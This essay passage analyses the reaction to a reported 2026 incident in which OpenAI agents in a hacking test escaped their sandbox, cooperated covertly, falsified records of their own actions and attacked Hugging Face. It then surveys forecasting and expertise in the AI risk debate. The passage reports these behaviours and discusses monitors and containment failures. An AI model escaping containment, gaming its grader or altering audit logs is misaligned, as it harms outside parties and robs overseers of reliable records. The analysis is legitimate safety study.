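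LeCun has a good case that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal in preventing the attack. OpenAI had a system that monitors agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it added the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran these checks itself, after it knew what to look for, but they still support LeCun's view.

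LeCun's remark about what the agents had been asked to do is harder to defend. It was a common reading in July, and Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their behaviour cheating, but by October Wijk and colleagues' report had been out for five weeks. LeCun may have meant that the agents were trying to get the high scores that training had rewarded. That is a fair description, but it is also roughly what safety researchers mean by misalignment.

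LeCun also infers too much from the fact that the attack was preventable, since preventable accidents still happen. In 2023 he said engineers would keep AI safe by testing weaker systems in isolation, and here the isolation failed during a test. If he answers that OpenAI isolated the system badly, then his calm depends on companies doing this properly. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also blamed OpenAI's management. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* points out that Bessent drew the opposite conclusion from LeCun, that companies must answer for such failures.

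Much of the interview was about motives. LeCun said people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" and called effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has taken up AI risk, "super toxic". De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, adds that LeCun worries less about human extinction than about dominant companies shaping regulation to shut out smaller rivals. One could just as easily say that LeCun has an agenda, since he runs a company developing an alternative to language models, but neither agenda explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

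Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, makes the engineering argument more precisely. In an interview quoted on the institute's website, she says OpenAI sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the attack. She adds that crediting the models with autonomy or intent lets OpenAI escape responsibility and makes its products look unstoppable.

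The record supports her on the engineering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the same hacking test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI paused such tests after an outage in early July, then resumed them on 7 July, before the leaders of its security response understood that agents were cooperating.

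Her point about intent matters less. An agent can break the rules of its task whether or not it has anything we would call intent, and companies still need to know why it did. OpenAI admitted that it should have acted on some of the early signs, so it did not fully absolve itself. But in its technical report it also blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which makes the attack sound more like bad luck than neglect.

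In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar, a software engineer, offers a constructive version of the same view. He was most struck that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Basic security practice is to keep an audit log out of reach of whatever it audits. He would also have monitored the network traffic. He says he would look hard at the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, before accepting an explanation in terms of alignment.

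The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that complex systems produce accidents even under flawless management. The essay compares the attack to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that got out of control in 1988 and infected about 10% of the internet. The worm did limited damage and led to a permanent emergency response team. The essay argues that we should likewise learn from accidents that do little damage and prepare for people who will use swarms of agents deliberately.

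This contradicts LeCun, because an accident cannot be both totally preventable and inevitable under flawless management. It is also less comforting than it sounds. Perrow wanted society to consider redesigning or abandoning some technologies. The essay replies that living with accidents may be less of a burden than redesign, which was true of the worm. But the dispute over catastrophic risk is about whether some accident will be far worse than redesign.

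### Readings that blame the goals

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote the Astral Codex Ten essay. He starts with points in the skeptics' favour, such as that a hacking test invites hacking and that OpenAI may have botched the environment. He accepts that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, but replies that misalignment was always going to work this way. In a famous thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible also does what it was told, and converts the whole world into paperclips.

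Alexander wrote before the August reports and assumed that nobody had told the agents to leave other companies alone. As far as the summary by Wijk and colleagues shows, the instructions did not mention other companies, but they did confine each agent to one approach, which makes his case somewhat stronger.

Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. This also weakens Alexander's claim that the attack was a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. His theory can accommodate this behaviour, because it also allows for habits that training has rewarded, and OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in teamwork. But because his theory fits both selfish and self-sacrificing agents, it predicts less than he suggests.

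The journalist Casey Newton wrote about the skeptics themselves in *A big week for AI denialism*, published in Platformer in late July. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. He answers the arguments that the attack was a marketing stunt, that software has no intent, and that the models were copying hacker stories from their training data. His replies are sensible. A company gains little by advertising that it lost control of its product for days, and whether a hacker is sentient matters little to the victim.

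But the people he quotes are Bluesky users such as Coffee Indiana and Archer. Refuting them tells us very little about named experts, and the word "denialism" encourages readers to think the experts have nothing better to say. Newton does answer Khlaaf's worry about intent, arguing that companies can be responsible for models they do not fully control. He says less about whether ordinary precautions would have been enough. He also describes the three arguments as invitations to stop thinking about AI, which explains their appeal but doesn't show whether they are true.

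Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, drew the most alarming conclusion. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as writing that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody can check that figure, because nobody knows how far away a takeover is. But researchers could test her prediction that within six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

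The table grades each reading by its best argument.

| Reading | Does it address the other side's argument? | New prediction | Appeal to motive | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Yes, on containment | None with a date | Frequent | 2 |
| Khlaaf | Yes, on engineering and intent | None | OpenAI's wish to avoid blame | 2 |
| Haldar | Yes, on monitoring and records | None | None | 2 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | No, it discusses how institutions should respond | Deliberate attacks will be worse | None | 1 |
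| Alexander | Yes, on "only doing what it was told" | None, though he asks what a smarter system would do | Slight | 2 |
| Newton | Yes, but the opponents are anonymous | None with a date | The comfort of not thinking about AI | 2 |
| Cotra | She was not replying to skeptics | Hidden operations feasible by about February 2027 | None | None |

### How both accounts can be true

The attack required both a failure of containment and a failure in the agents' behaviour, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other. Hugging Face would have been safe if OpenAI's sandbox had been perfect, because the same agents would have tried to get out and failed. It would also have been safe if the agents had stopped and reported that their tasks looked impossible, even with the same flaws in the sandbox. OpenAI's technical report draws separate lessons for security and for alignment.

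The disagreement that remains is about whether better containment will keep working as AI becomes more capable. Several facts would help to settle it:

- **Whether the behaviour survives good conditions.** OpenAI could give the same model solvable tasks, its usual instructions and a sandbox with a harmless gap left in it on purpose. If the model ignored the gap, the engineering account would look better. If it went through, repairing sandboxes would only be hiding the problem. The outside investigators could not run such a test because OpenAI had locked the main model away.
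- **Whether retraining removes it.** OpenAI found that agents probed beyond their limits more often as one training run went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. If models trained without those rewards stop doing it, this was a fault with an ordinary repair.
- **Whether other companies' models do the same.** OpenAI's sandbox can explain only OpenAI's accident. According to Platformer, the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.
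- **How much further the agents would have gone.** The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the things METR thinks investigators should find out. It was outside the scope of the August investigation, as was the period from 13 to 19 July, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Both camps could support a fuller inquiry. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a crash. Haldar, from the other camp, wanted accounts of the attack to read more like that board's reports.

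### Who changed their mind

Newton made the clearest correction. He had told readers that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, and he said in his later column that this was wrong. New evidence, not a skeptic's criticism, prompted the correction and left him more worried than before.

In October, LeCun reached the same conclusion he had held for years, and De Agostini's summary of the interview includes no reply to the finding about the agents' instructions. Khlaaf had less reason to revise her view, because the August reports supported much of what she had said about engineering.

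Among those who take the danger seriously, Alexander wrote that none of this was "conceptually new or surprising", while Cotra titled her Planned Obsolescence essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had seen far more of the evidence than Alexander had when he wrote, including the scale of the cooperation and the falsified records. If those details surprised someone who had spent years thinking about AI takeover, they can't count as predictions of the theory.

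How strongly the attack supports the safety researchers' theory depends on how likely each side thought such an incident was. Suppose safety researchers had given an 80% chance of one by the end of 2026, and skeptics had given 40%. The attack should then double the odds that the safety researchers' theory is right. If the skeptics had said 70%, because they expected careless security, the attack should hardly change those odds. Neither side seems to have published a figure, so nobody can say which example is closer to the truth. Alexander attributes to earlier critics the narrower view that language models have no goals and only predict the next word. The attack is more damaging to that view, because hundreds of agents worked for several days towards something that nobody at OpenAI had asked for.

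## What evidence would count against dismissing the risk

People on both sides could interpret the Hugging Face attack to suit their own theories. One purpose of public standards is to make this harder by having both sides agree beforehand on what would count as evidence.

Machine learning has good standards of evidence for performance. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, ideally with held-out problems that the models did not train on and so can't have memorised. But the field has no agreed test for whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

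Some existential risks can be estimated from physical evidence. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by Narayanan and Kapoor in July 2024, describes how scientists estimate the risk from asteroids. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from records of thousands of small ones, and they use data from nuclear weapons tests to help calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Anyone who thinks the resulting figure is too high has to find a fault in the data or the physics.

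### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too poorly supported for governments to base policy on them. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify an estimate.

The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, who form the reference class. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

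A forecaster could instead derive the figure from a theory, as with asteroids. Some have estimated the computing power needed for human-level AI by assuming it equals that of the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this estimate much less reliable than the asteroid calculation, and it does not cover loss of control.

The remaining evidence is personal judgement. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with training and a strong record in forecasting) put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, did not materially change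 either group's forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why we can't learn whom to trust on AI risk from forecasters' records on other questions. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Their scores on a range of ordinary questions would be so close that telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

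*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, defends the use of such probabilities partly because they let others track who predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good reason to publish forecasts of progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support. But it doesn't address their point that accuracy on those forecasts may not carry over to forecasts of extinction.

### Whether an estimate near zero does any better

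Someone who puts the risk at one in a million needs a reference class or a theory as much as someone who puts it at 10%. The most tempting reference class is AI's record so far. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal accepts that an estimate based on deaths from AI would probably be very low. But that estimate would describe current AI, and people who fear a catastrophe are mostly worried about future AI.

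A long record of tiny estimates for events that never happened is some evidence of skill, because scoring rules penalize forecasters who underrate rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives one-in-a-million odds to each of a hundred independent events that each have a 1% chance. There is a 63% chance that at least one will happen, and the forecaster would then score very badly under the logarithmic rule. Narayanan and Kapoor can't use such a record to support a low estimate for AI, though, since they argue that skill at forecasting other events doesn't transfer to AI extinction.

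They give several reasons why estimates might be too high. For example, people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can signal commitment to the safety community. In a note they acknowledge reasons why estimates might be too low, but find these less persuasive and call them "out of scope". They put the burden of proof on people who cite high estimates to justify restrictive policies. That may be a fair rule for policy, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

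Narayanan and Kapoor are less cautious about policy in the essay. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this later. A reader asked in the comments whether uncertainty counts against both sides. It does, and anyone who says that a policy will raise the risk needs to explain where the risk comes from. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to help if the risk is high as well.

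Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters mostly keep the views they started with, because so little evidence could change them. If so, this applies to skeptics too. They can address this by saying in advance which developments would count against their view.

### What would change Narayanan's mind

In April 2025, Narayanan spoke with Ajeya Cotra, who was later one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In their conversation, published by Asterisk as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra asked whether a fairly general personal assistant that "worked out of the box" in 2025 or 2026 would shift his thinking about how quickly AI will affect the real world. The assistant would send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. He answered that it "would definitely be a big shift".

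That period is almost over, and the condition does not seem to have been met. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in about a year. Scores may well have risen further in 2026, but travellers need an assistant that almost never books the wrong city. According to the essay list of AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan's group was still trying to quantify what it calls the capability-reliability gap in February 2026.

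Narayanan named or accepted several other conditions in the same conversation. He added one more in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote.

| Development | Narayanan's response | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, but too slow and costly to sell | "That would be super convincing" (April 2025) | No clear demonstration |
| A real-world skill, such as driving, learned mostly in a lab | The most convincing kind of experiment (April 2025) | Hard to verify, because outsiders don't know what companies train on |
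| Cyberattackers gaining on defenders as AI improves | It would suggest a level of capability at which to consider "where to apply the brakes" (April 2025) | Unclear, since the July attack shows that agents can break in but not how the balance is changing |
| A trial in which AI talks random high school students through making smallpox | "I could see some version of a pause being warranted" (April 2025) | No published trial has shown this |
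| AI companies deferring to AI on broad matters, including procurement and large sums of money | "really strong evidence" (April 2025) | Partial at most, since faster research at Anthropic doesn't show deference of this kind |
| A discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement | His framework holds "unless and until" this happens (July 2026) | Closer, but not shown |

In the smallpox case, he added the condition that a pause would have to keep the capability away from attackers, which it wouldn't if freely available models were just as good. There has been some movement towards that case. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and that GPT-5.2 seems to give people with basic training meaningful help. But a company's own rating is much weaker evidence than a trial.

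Few people in this dispute have been as specific as Narayanan, but most of his conditions concern how fast AI will change the world. A flawless travel assistant, for example, would be strong evidence against the claim that adoption will be slow, but hardly any evidence against the claim that people can control AI. Some conditions also depend on measurements nobody takes regularly. For cyberattacks, he would like to see contests like the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems competed against one another until the US defence research agency DARPA ended it in 2016.

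It is also unclear how much a laboratory breakthrough would matter to Narayanan. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* tells readers that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make them more skeptical of its thesis, which is about slow effects, not slow invention. Recursive self-improvement would be such a breakthrough, yet he lists it as a possible exception. The keynote outline in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) has a part on why he isn't losing sleep over it.

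Thorstad's 2024 challenge to find a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially also works as a condition, though only for the singularity hypothesis.

Prakash Narayanan (not to be confused with Arvind Narayanan), a techno-optimist commentator and former investment banker, comes much closer to pure dismissal. In a 2026 interview with podcaster Liron Shapira, he called the chance of doom by 2050 "literally zero", though at another point he allowed "maybe 5% on the high end". Shapira asked whether he could imagine an incident far more shocking than the Hugging Face attack that would make him take doom seriously. He replied that he already expected "way, way crazier things".

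No evidence can change a probability of zero, if it is meant literally, because multiplying odds of zero by any factor leaves them at zero. But his argument suggests a better test than shocking incidents. He thinks no AI could take control of the future because somebody has to pay for every data centre. An AI system that earned its own money and bought computing power without human approval would weaken that argument well before anyone died.

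### Which observations separate the views

Benchmark scores do little to show which view is right, because Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* authors wrote in a joint Asterisk article that they all expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks measure real jobs poorly, so an AI could fix isolated software problems better than any person and still be unable to replace software engineers. The *AI 2027* authors agree that there is a gap between benchmarks and real jobs but think it is smaller, and they give more weight to tests of AI research.

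One of those tests is RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems on which a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. Epoch AI reports a best score of 1.13 for 2025, on five of the seven problems. But AI agents failed in both of the 2026 case studies of open-ended research. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems are "clean" and give quick feedback, unlike most research. So far the comparison supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of what benchmarks measure, though two cases are weak evidence.

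Fully automated AI research would be more informative, especially if observers could see whether systems that excelled at it soon excelled at medicine, law and running companies. Cotra and Narayanan discuss a smaller test that doesn't require such a breakthrough. In that test, an AI would try to learn a language to human fluency from little more than a phrasebook.

Reliable work over long periods would also help to decide between the views. METR measures the length of software task that a system completes 80% of the time, but an employee who failed one assignment in five would not keep the job for long. If an agent worked unsupervised for weeks in an unfamiliar organisation and made very few serious mistakes, that would be hard to reconcile with the view that reliability comes only from long practice in the real world.

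Even these results would not settle the whole dispute, because a highly capable system might still obey people. The tests suggested after the Hugging Face attack, such as checking whether agents still break out when their tasks are solvable, would give more direct evidence about control.

### How forecasts of progress have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but forecasts of AI capabilities can often be checked, and many experts have guessed too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how well the best AI system would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, about five years ahead of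 the median forecast.

The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader cautioned that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had together solved three, though none of them had solved more than one. The forecast was still badly wrong, but the jump in ability was smaller than it appears from the percentages.

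Forecasts for METR's measure look similar. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert expected the best system to manage tasks of 3.4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

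The 2022 tournament gives the longest record. Superforecasters had given AI systems a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so, and domain experts had given 8.6%. Participants overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

Low forecasts of this kind count against skeptics who rely on human-level AI being far off, but they don't show that anyone underestimated the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. It is also possible to expect rapid progress without expecting catastrophe. Prakash Narayanan, an extreme example, expects recursive self-improvement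 within a year and still sees no danger of extinction.

People who take catastrophe seriously have also overestimated how quickly things would change. Three-quarters of the 421 forecasters in the survey that Epoch AI analysed thought human-level AI had more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. The survey's median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 80.9%. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real share. But they did not consistently overestimate the pace, since their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual) and for the revenue of leading AI companies. Events also moved more slowly than *AI 2027* described, according to its own authors.

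Some missed forecasts were about harm. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* observes that many people expected AI to be manipulating elections by 2025, and that this had not happened. This is more relevant to the dispute than a missed coding score, because it suggests that people who correctly foresee what AI can do may still overestimate the damage others will do with it.

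## Whose judgement counts in machine learning

Longino's condition of tempered equality lets some people have more authority than others on a subject, but only if they have earned it on that subject. Knowing what an AI system will be able to do is different from knowing how much harm will follow, so expertise in the first does not by itself earn authority on the second. An outsider therefore needs to know who is qualified to judge catastrophic risk before asking whether machine learning gives its critics a fair hearing.

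### Who is qualified

Explaining the July attack on Hugging Face took several kinds of knowledge. People who train models could explain that the agents went to such lengths to fool a grader OpenAI wasn't using because training had rewarded high scores. Haldar, a software engineer, saw that nobody should have let the agents alter the records of their own actions. Neither kind of knowledge is enough to explain why, in June, the people on call at OpenAI thought they didn't need to stop the tests. Sociologists such as Perrow have studied organisational failures like this for decades.

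Judging the chance of a catastrophe takes still more kinds of expertise. Biologists know how hard it would be to make and spread a pathogen with an AI's help. Philosophers can check whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, and forecasters know how often people who feel sure turn out to be wrong. Someone who trains models for a living is a good judge of what current methods can do and where they fail, but is an educated layperson on most of these other matters.

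In his ICML keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gave the example of Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted about a decade ago that radiologists would be all but extinct within five years. Hospitals have since adopted AI enthusiastically and employ more radiologists than before, partly because demand for scans rises when they become quicker and cheaper to read. Hinton knew a great deal about neural networks, but his prediction also depended on how hospitals work. His forecast about human extinction also depends on matters outside his field, though his mistake about radiologists doesn't show that it is wrong.

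A skeptic could reply that one kind of expertise is sometimes enough. Suppose people would lose control of AI for good only if four things happened: somebody builds a capable enough system, it pursues goals nobody intended, containment fails, and nobody regains control. If each has an even chance given the ones before it, the risk is about 6%. A machine learning researcher who could show that the first has only a 1 in 10,000 chance would lower the risk to 1 in 80,000, without knowing anything about the other three.

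The arithmetic is right, and people who warn of losing control do need broader knowledge than people who dismiss the idea. But the researcher would have to show that the first step is that unlikely, and researchers disagree widely about when capable systems will arrive. The figure also covers only catastrophes in which AI escapes human control, and leaves out those in which someone uses AI to make a weapon.

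Kou and colleagues reject a common excuse for machine learning researchers who make careless claims about society, which is that scientists have no training in social and political questions. The excuse would also be awkward for a skeptic. A researcher who won't answer for a claim that some method will help patients, because he has no training in social questions, can hardly expect others to defer to him when he says that AI will do no great harm.

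### Prizes as arguments

Turing Award winners disagree about the danger from AI, so deferring to the most decorated researcher can't replace the hard work of sorting out which expertise bears on which question. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 award for work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, while LeCun calls AI takeover science fiction. Anyone who cites one winner as proof that the danger is real, or that it is imaginary, has to explain why at least one other winner is wrong.

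Counting two against one doesn't help either, because three people are a tiny sample and the judges did not choose them for their views on risk. Prizewinners also disagree about the technology itself. According to the NeurIPS (2025) preview of invited talks, Richard Sutton, who won the award for 2024, was to tell the December 2025 conference that AI has "to an extent" lost its way and needs agents that learn continually.

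In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% of respondents said that concern about future AI comes largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. The award rules out a failure to understand neural networks as the reason for Hinton's and Bengio's concern, or for LeCun's lack of it. It doesn't settle which of them is right.

### How the field decides who is an insider

*Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (Tao and Varshney, 2021) applies an old debate in sociology to machine learning. In 1972, Robert Merton described the "insider doctrine" that members of a group have special access to knowledge about it. In its strong form, outsiders can't reach the same findings as insiders, while in its weaker form the two groups tend to ask different questions. Merton thought research needs both, because outsiders may notice what insiders take for granted. Longino makes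 much the same case for critics who don't share a community's assumptions.

In research on AI and society, being an insider can mean having suffered from a biased system or belonging to the machine learning field. These meanings conflict when few people from the harmed group have worked in machine learning. Tao and Varshney studied who writes machine learning preprints and found that women and researchers from underrepresented racial groups were more likely to work on society-related topics. So if the field takes those topics less seriously, it also gives less weight to these researchers' judgement. The study covers fairness and the use of AI for social good, but not the risk of human extinction.

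They also use the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term "boundary work", the effort to settle what counts as science and who may claim to do it. In nanotechnology, for example, the early communities in the field widened its definition, and others, including entrepreneurs and university scientists, joined as money became available. When the early communities saw a threat to their identity and resources, they narrowed the definition again.

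The 2009 AAAI panel was doing boundary work when it attributed fears of an intelligence explosion to "futurists and science-fiction authors", which marked the idea as coming from outside the field. The boundary has moved a long way since then, and in 2026 a leading machine learning conference hosted a workshop on self-improving AI. Safety researchers do boundary work too. When Yampolskiy says that AI researchers are often the wrong experts, he draws the boundary so that his own specialty is inside it.

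A field can also come to draw on a narrower range of judgement without anyone intending it. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, describe how one design, the transformer, spread from translation to vision, speech and protein folding. This makes it easier for researchers to read papers from other areas, but developers have less need of people who know a particular subject, and other methods lose support for reasons besides merit. For example, networks of "spiking" neurons, which compute more as brains do and use far less energy, never caught on, largely because they are hard to run on standard chips. If everyone learns the same methods, fewer people will think to question the assumptions behind them.

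Narayanan told his ICML audience that the field admires deep technical skill and gives lower status to judgement about what systems should do. He suggested that perhaps half the conference's papers should be about evaluating AI, though he admitted he was "just throwing a number out there". ICML has no dedicated track for such papers, but NeurIPS does.

Kou and colleagues also argue that outside critics, such as regulators, journalists and affected communities, have to learn how the technology works before anyone will listen to them, while few machine learning researchers make a similar effort to understand them. They base this on theory and examples, not measurements. The claim does fit the dispute over AI catastrophe, where a computer scientist can publish an essay about superintelligence without having read any philosophy, but a philosopher who knew nothing about neural networks would get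 little attention.

### Who has the models, and what their employees may say

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, Science, 2023) found that industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, and that the share of papers at leading conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimated that companies' share of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

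Universities still have some influence, since they produce most of the highly cited research, according to the Stanford report. But a professor who doubts a company's claim about its best model usually can't build a comparable one to check. Critics need the company's permission to see the evidence, and the company may attach conditions, as OpenAI did for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Such conditions hamper people equally whether they want to show that a model is safe or unsafe.

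People with access to the evidence are often not free to discuss it. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She lost her job in the dispute, and she and Google still disagree about whether she resigned. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it by threatening to take away shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months, for competitive reasons.

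An outsider can therefore infer very little from the silence of a company's employees. If few of them publicly say that its models are dangerous, or that its warnings are overblown, the rest may have no such criticism, or they may have signed an agreement that limits what they can say.

### Who gets the stage at ICML and NeurIPS

Conference organisers choose the invited speakers, so the speaker list gives some idea of whose judgement they want the field to hear. NeurIPS had six invited talks in 2025, and ICML (2026) also lists six speakers. Most of the twelve work on subjects other than AI risk, such as drug discovery, economics or the mathematics of learning. Melanie Mitchell was one of the twelve, but her talk was about how to test the abilities of language models, not whether they are dangerous.

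In two of the twelve talks, Narayanan's keynote and a NeurIPS talk by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, the speakers questioned the focus on superintelligence. Tufekci argued that it distracts from what existing AI can do to society's ways of telling what is true, sincere or even human. She thinks AI that is merely good enough "can unleash chaos and destruction" long before anything more general arrives.

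On the other side, ICML invited Verena Rieser, who leads research at Google DeepMind on aligning its most advanced models. In 2025 the social scientist Frauke Kreuter spoke there on "adaptive alignment", according to Conference Intel's *International Conference on Machine Learning 2025*, an unofficial summary. ICML's invited speakers therefore include people who work on alignment, but none of the twelve is best known for warning of extinction, as Bengio and Russell now are.

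Narayanan's talk addressed the dispute most directly. He said it was "a little bit silly" to assume that once AI can improve itself, human-like AI and then superintelligence will follow almost automatically. He treats these, and AI that transforms the economy, as separate achievements. He argued that some tasks have limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. For example, nobody will forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too fast. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this.

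Narayanan rejected some people's hope that alignment will make it safe for AI systems to own companies and hire and fire people. He said such a future would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy even if the systems were aligned, and that people who treat it as inevitable seem to be "against safety, not for safety".

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks alignment is all there is to safety. But many safety researchers want to prevent that future too, and the *AI 2027* team had agreed with Narayanan in writing that nobody should give AI enough power to cause a catastrophe. They could have struck the sentence out of a joint article, whereas a keynote audience can only ask questions afterwards. The passage also makes Narayanan an odd ally for people who dismiss the risk, because a society run by AI-owned companies would be close to a permanent loss of human control.

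The next NeurIPS opens on 6 December 2026, with 13 invited speakers in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. In its newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) lists AI's ethical, social and environmental impact among their subjects, and doesn't mention catastrophe or loss of control.

On this evidence, flagship conferences give little time to either warnings or dismissals of catastrophe. They have invited people who want the field to talk less about superintelligence slightly more often than people who want it to worry more, but one different invitation would change that. To find a bias, someone would need to sort ten years of talks by what the speakers argued, not by where they worked. For example, Pascale Fung, who spoke at ICML in 2026, co-founded AMI Labs with LeCun but has also advised the United Nations on governing AI.

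### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Two years earlier, thirteen current and former employees, several of them anonymous, had signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking companies to let their staff speak publicly about risks. The two letters are about different things, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, more than 1,100 people probably wouldn't have signed if they all expected to be punished for it.

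The number of signatures is weak evidence of whether the letter is right, and someone who rejects "most researchers aren't worried" as an argument can't consistently accept "1,100 employees are worried". The signatories know things that outsiders don't, which is a reason to read the letter carefully. But they chose to sign, and colleagues who disagreed had no opposing letter to sign.

Whether their dissent counts depends on how the companies responded. A published reply to the letter's reasoning would be grade 2 on the scale of uptake, and a policy change that a company attributes to the letter would be grade 3. An unattributed change would be hard to interpret, because the attack on Hugging Face in the same month gave every company a separate reason for caution. Under tempered equality, a single junior engineer with a good argument should also get a hearing without first finding a thousand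 co-signatories.

### Whether standing still favours the skeptics

It is also unclear how far the letter was dissent. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that it would likely be good to "elegantly slow the development" of AI if that were possible. An Anthropic employee who called for a slower pace in July, when the letter appeared, was not contradicting him.

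Skeptics can argue that people with rank and money now support the warnings about AI risk, so skeptics are the ones who need protection from their influence. In 2009 the leading scientific society in AI could dismiss the worry, and a young researcher who took it seriously risked looking foolish. Now the founders of a leading AI company share it, two of the three 2018 prizewinners have signed a statement about extinction, and large laboratories employ teams to work on alignment.

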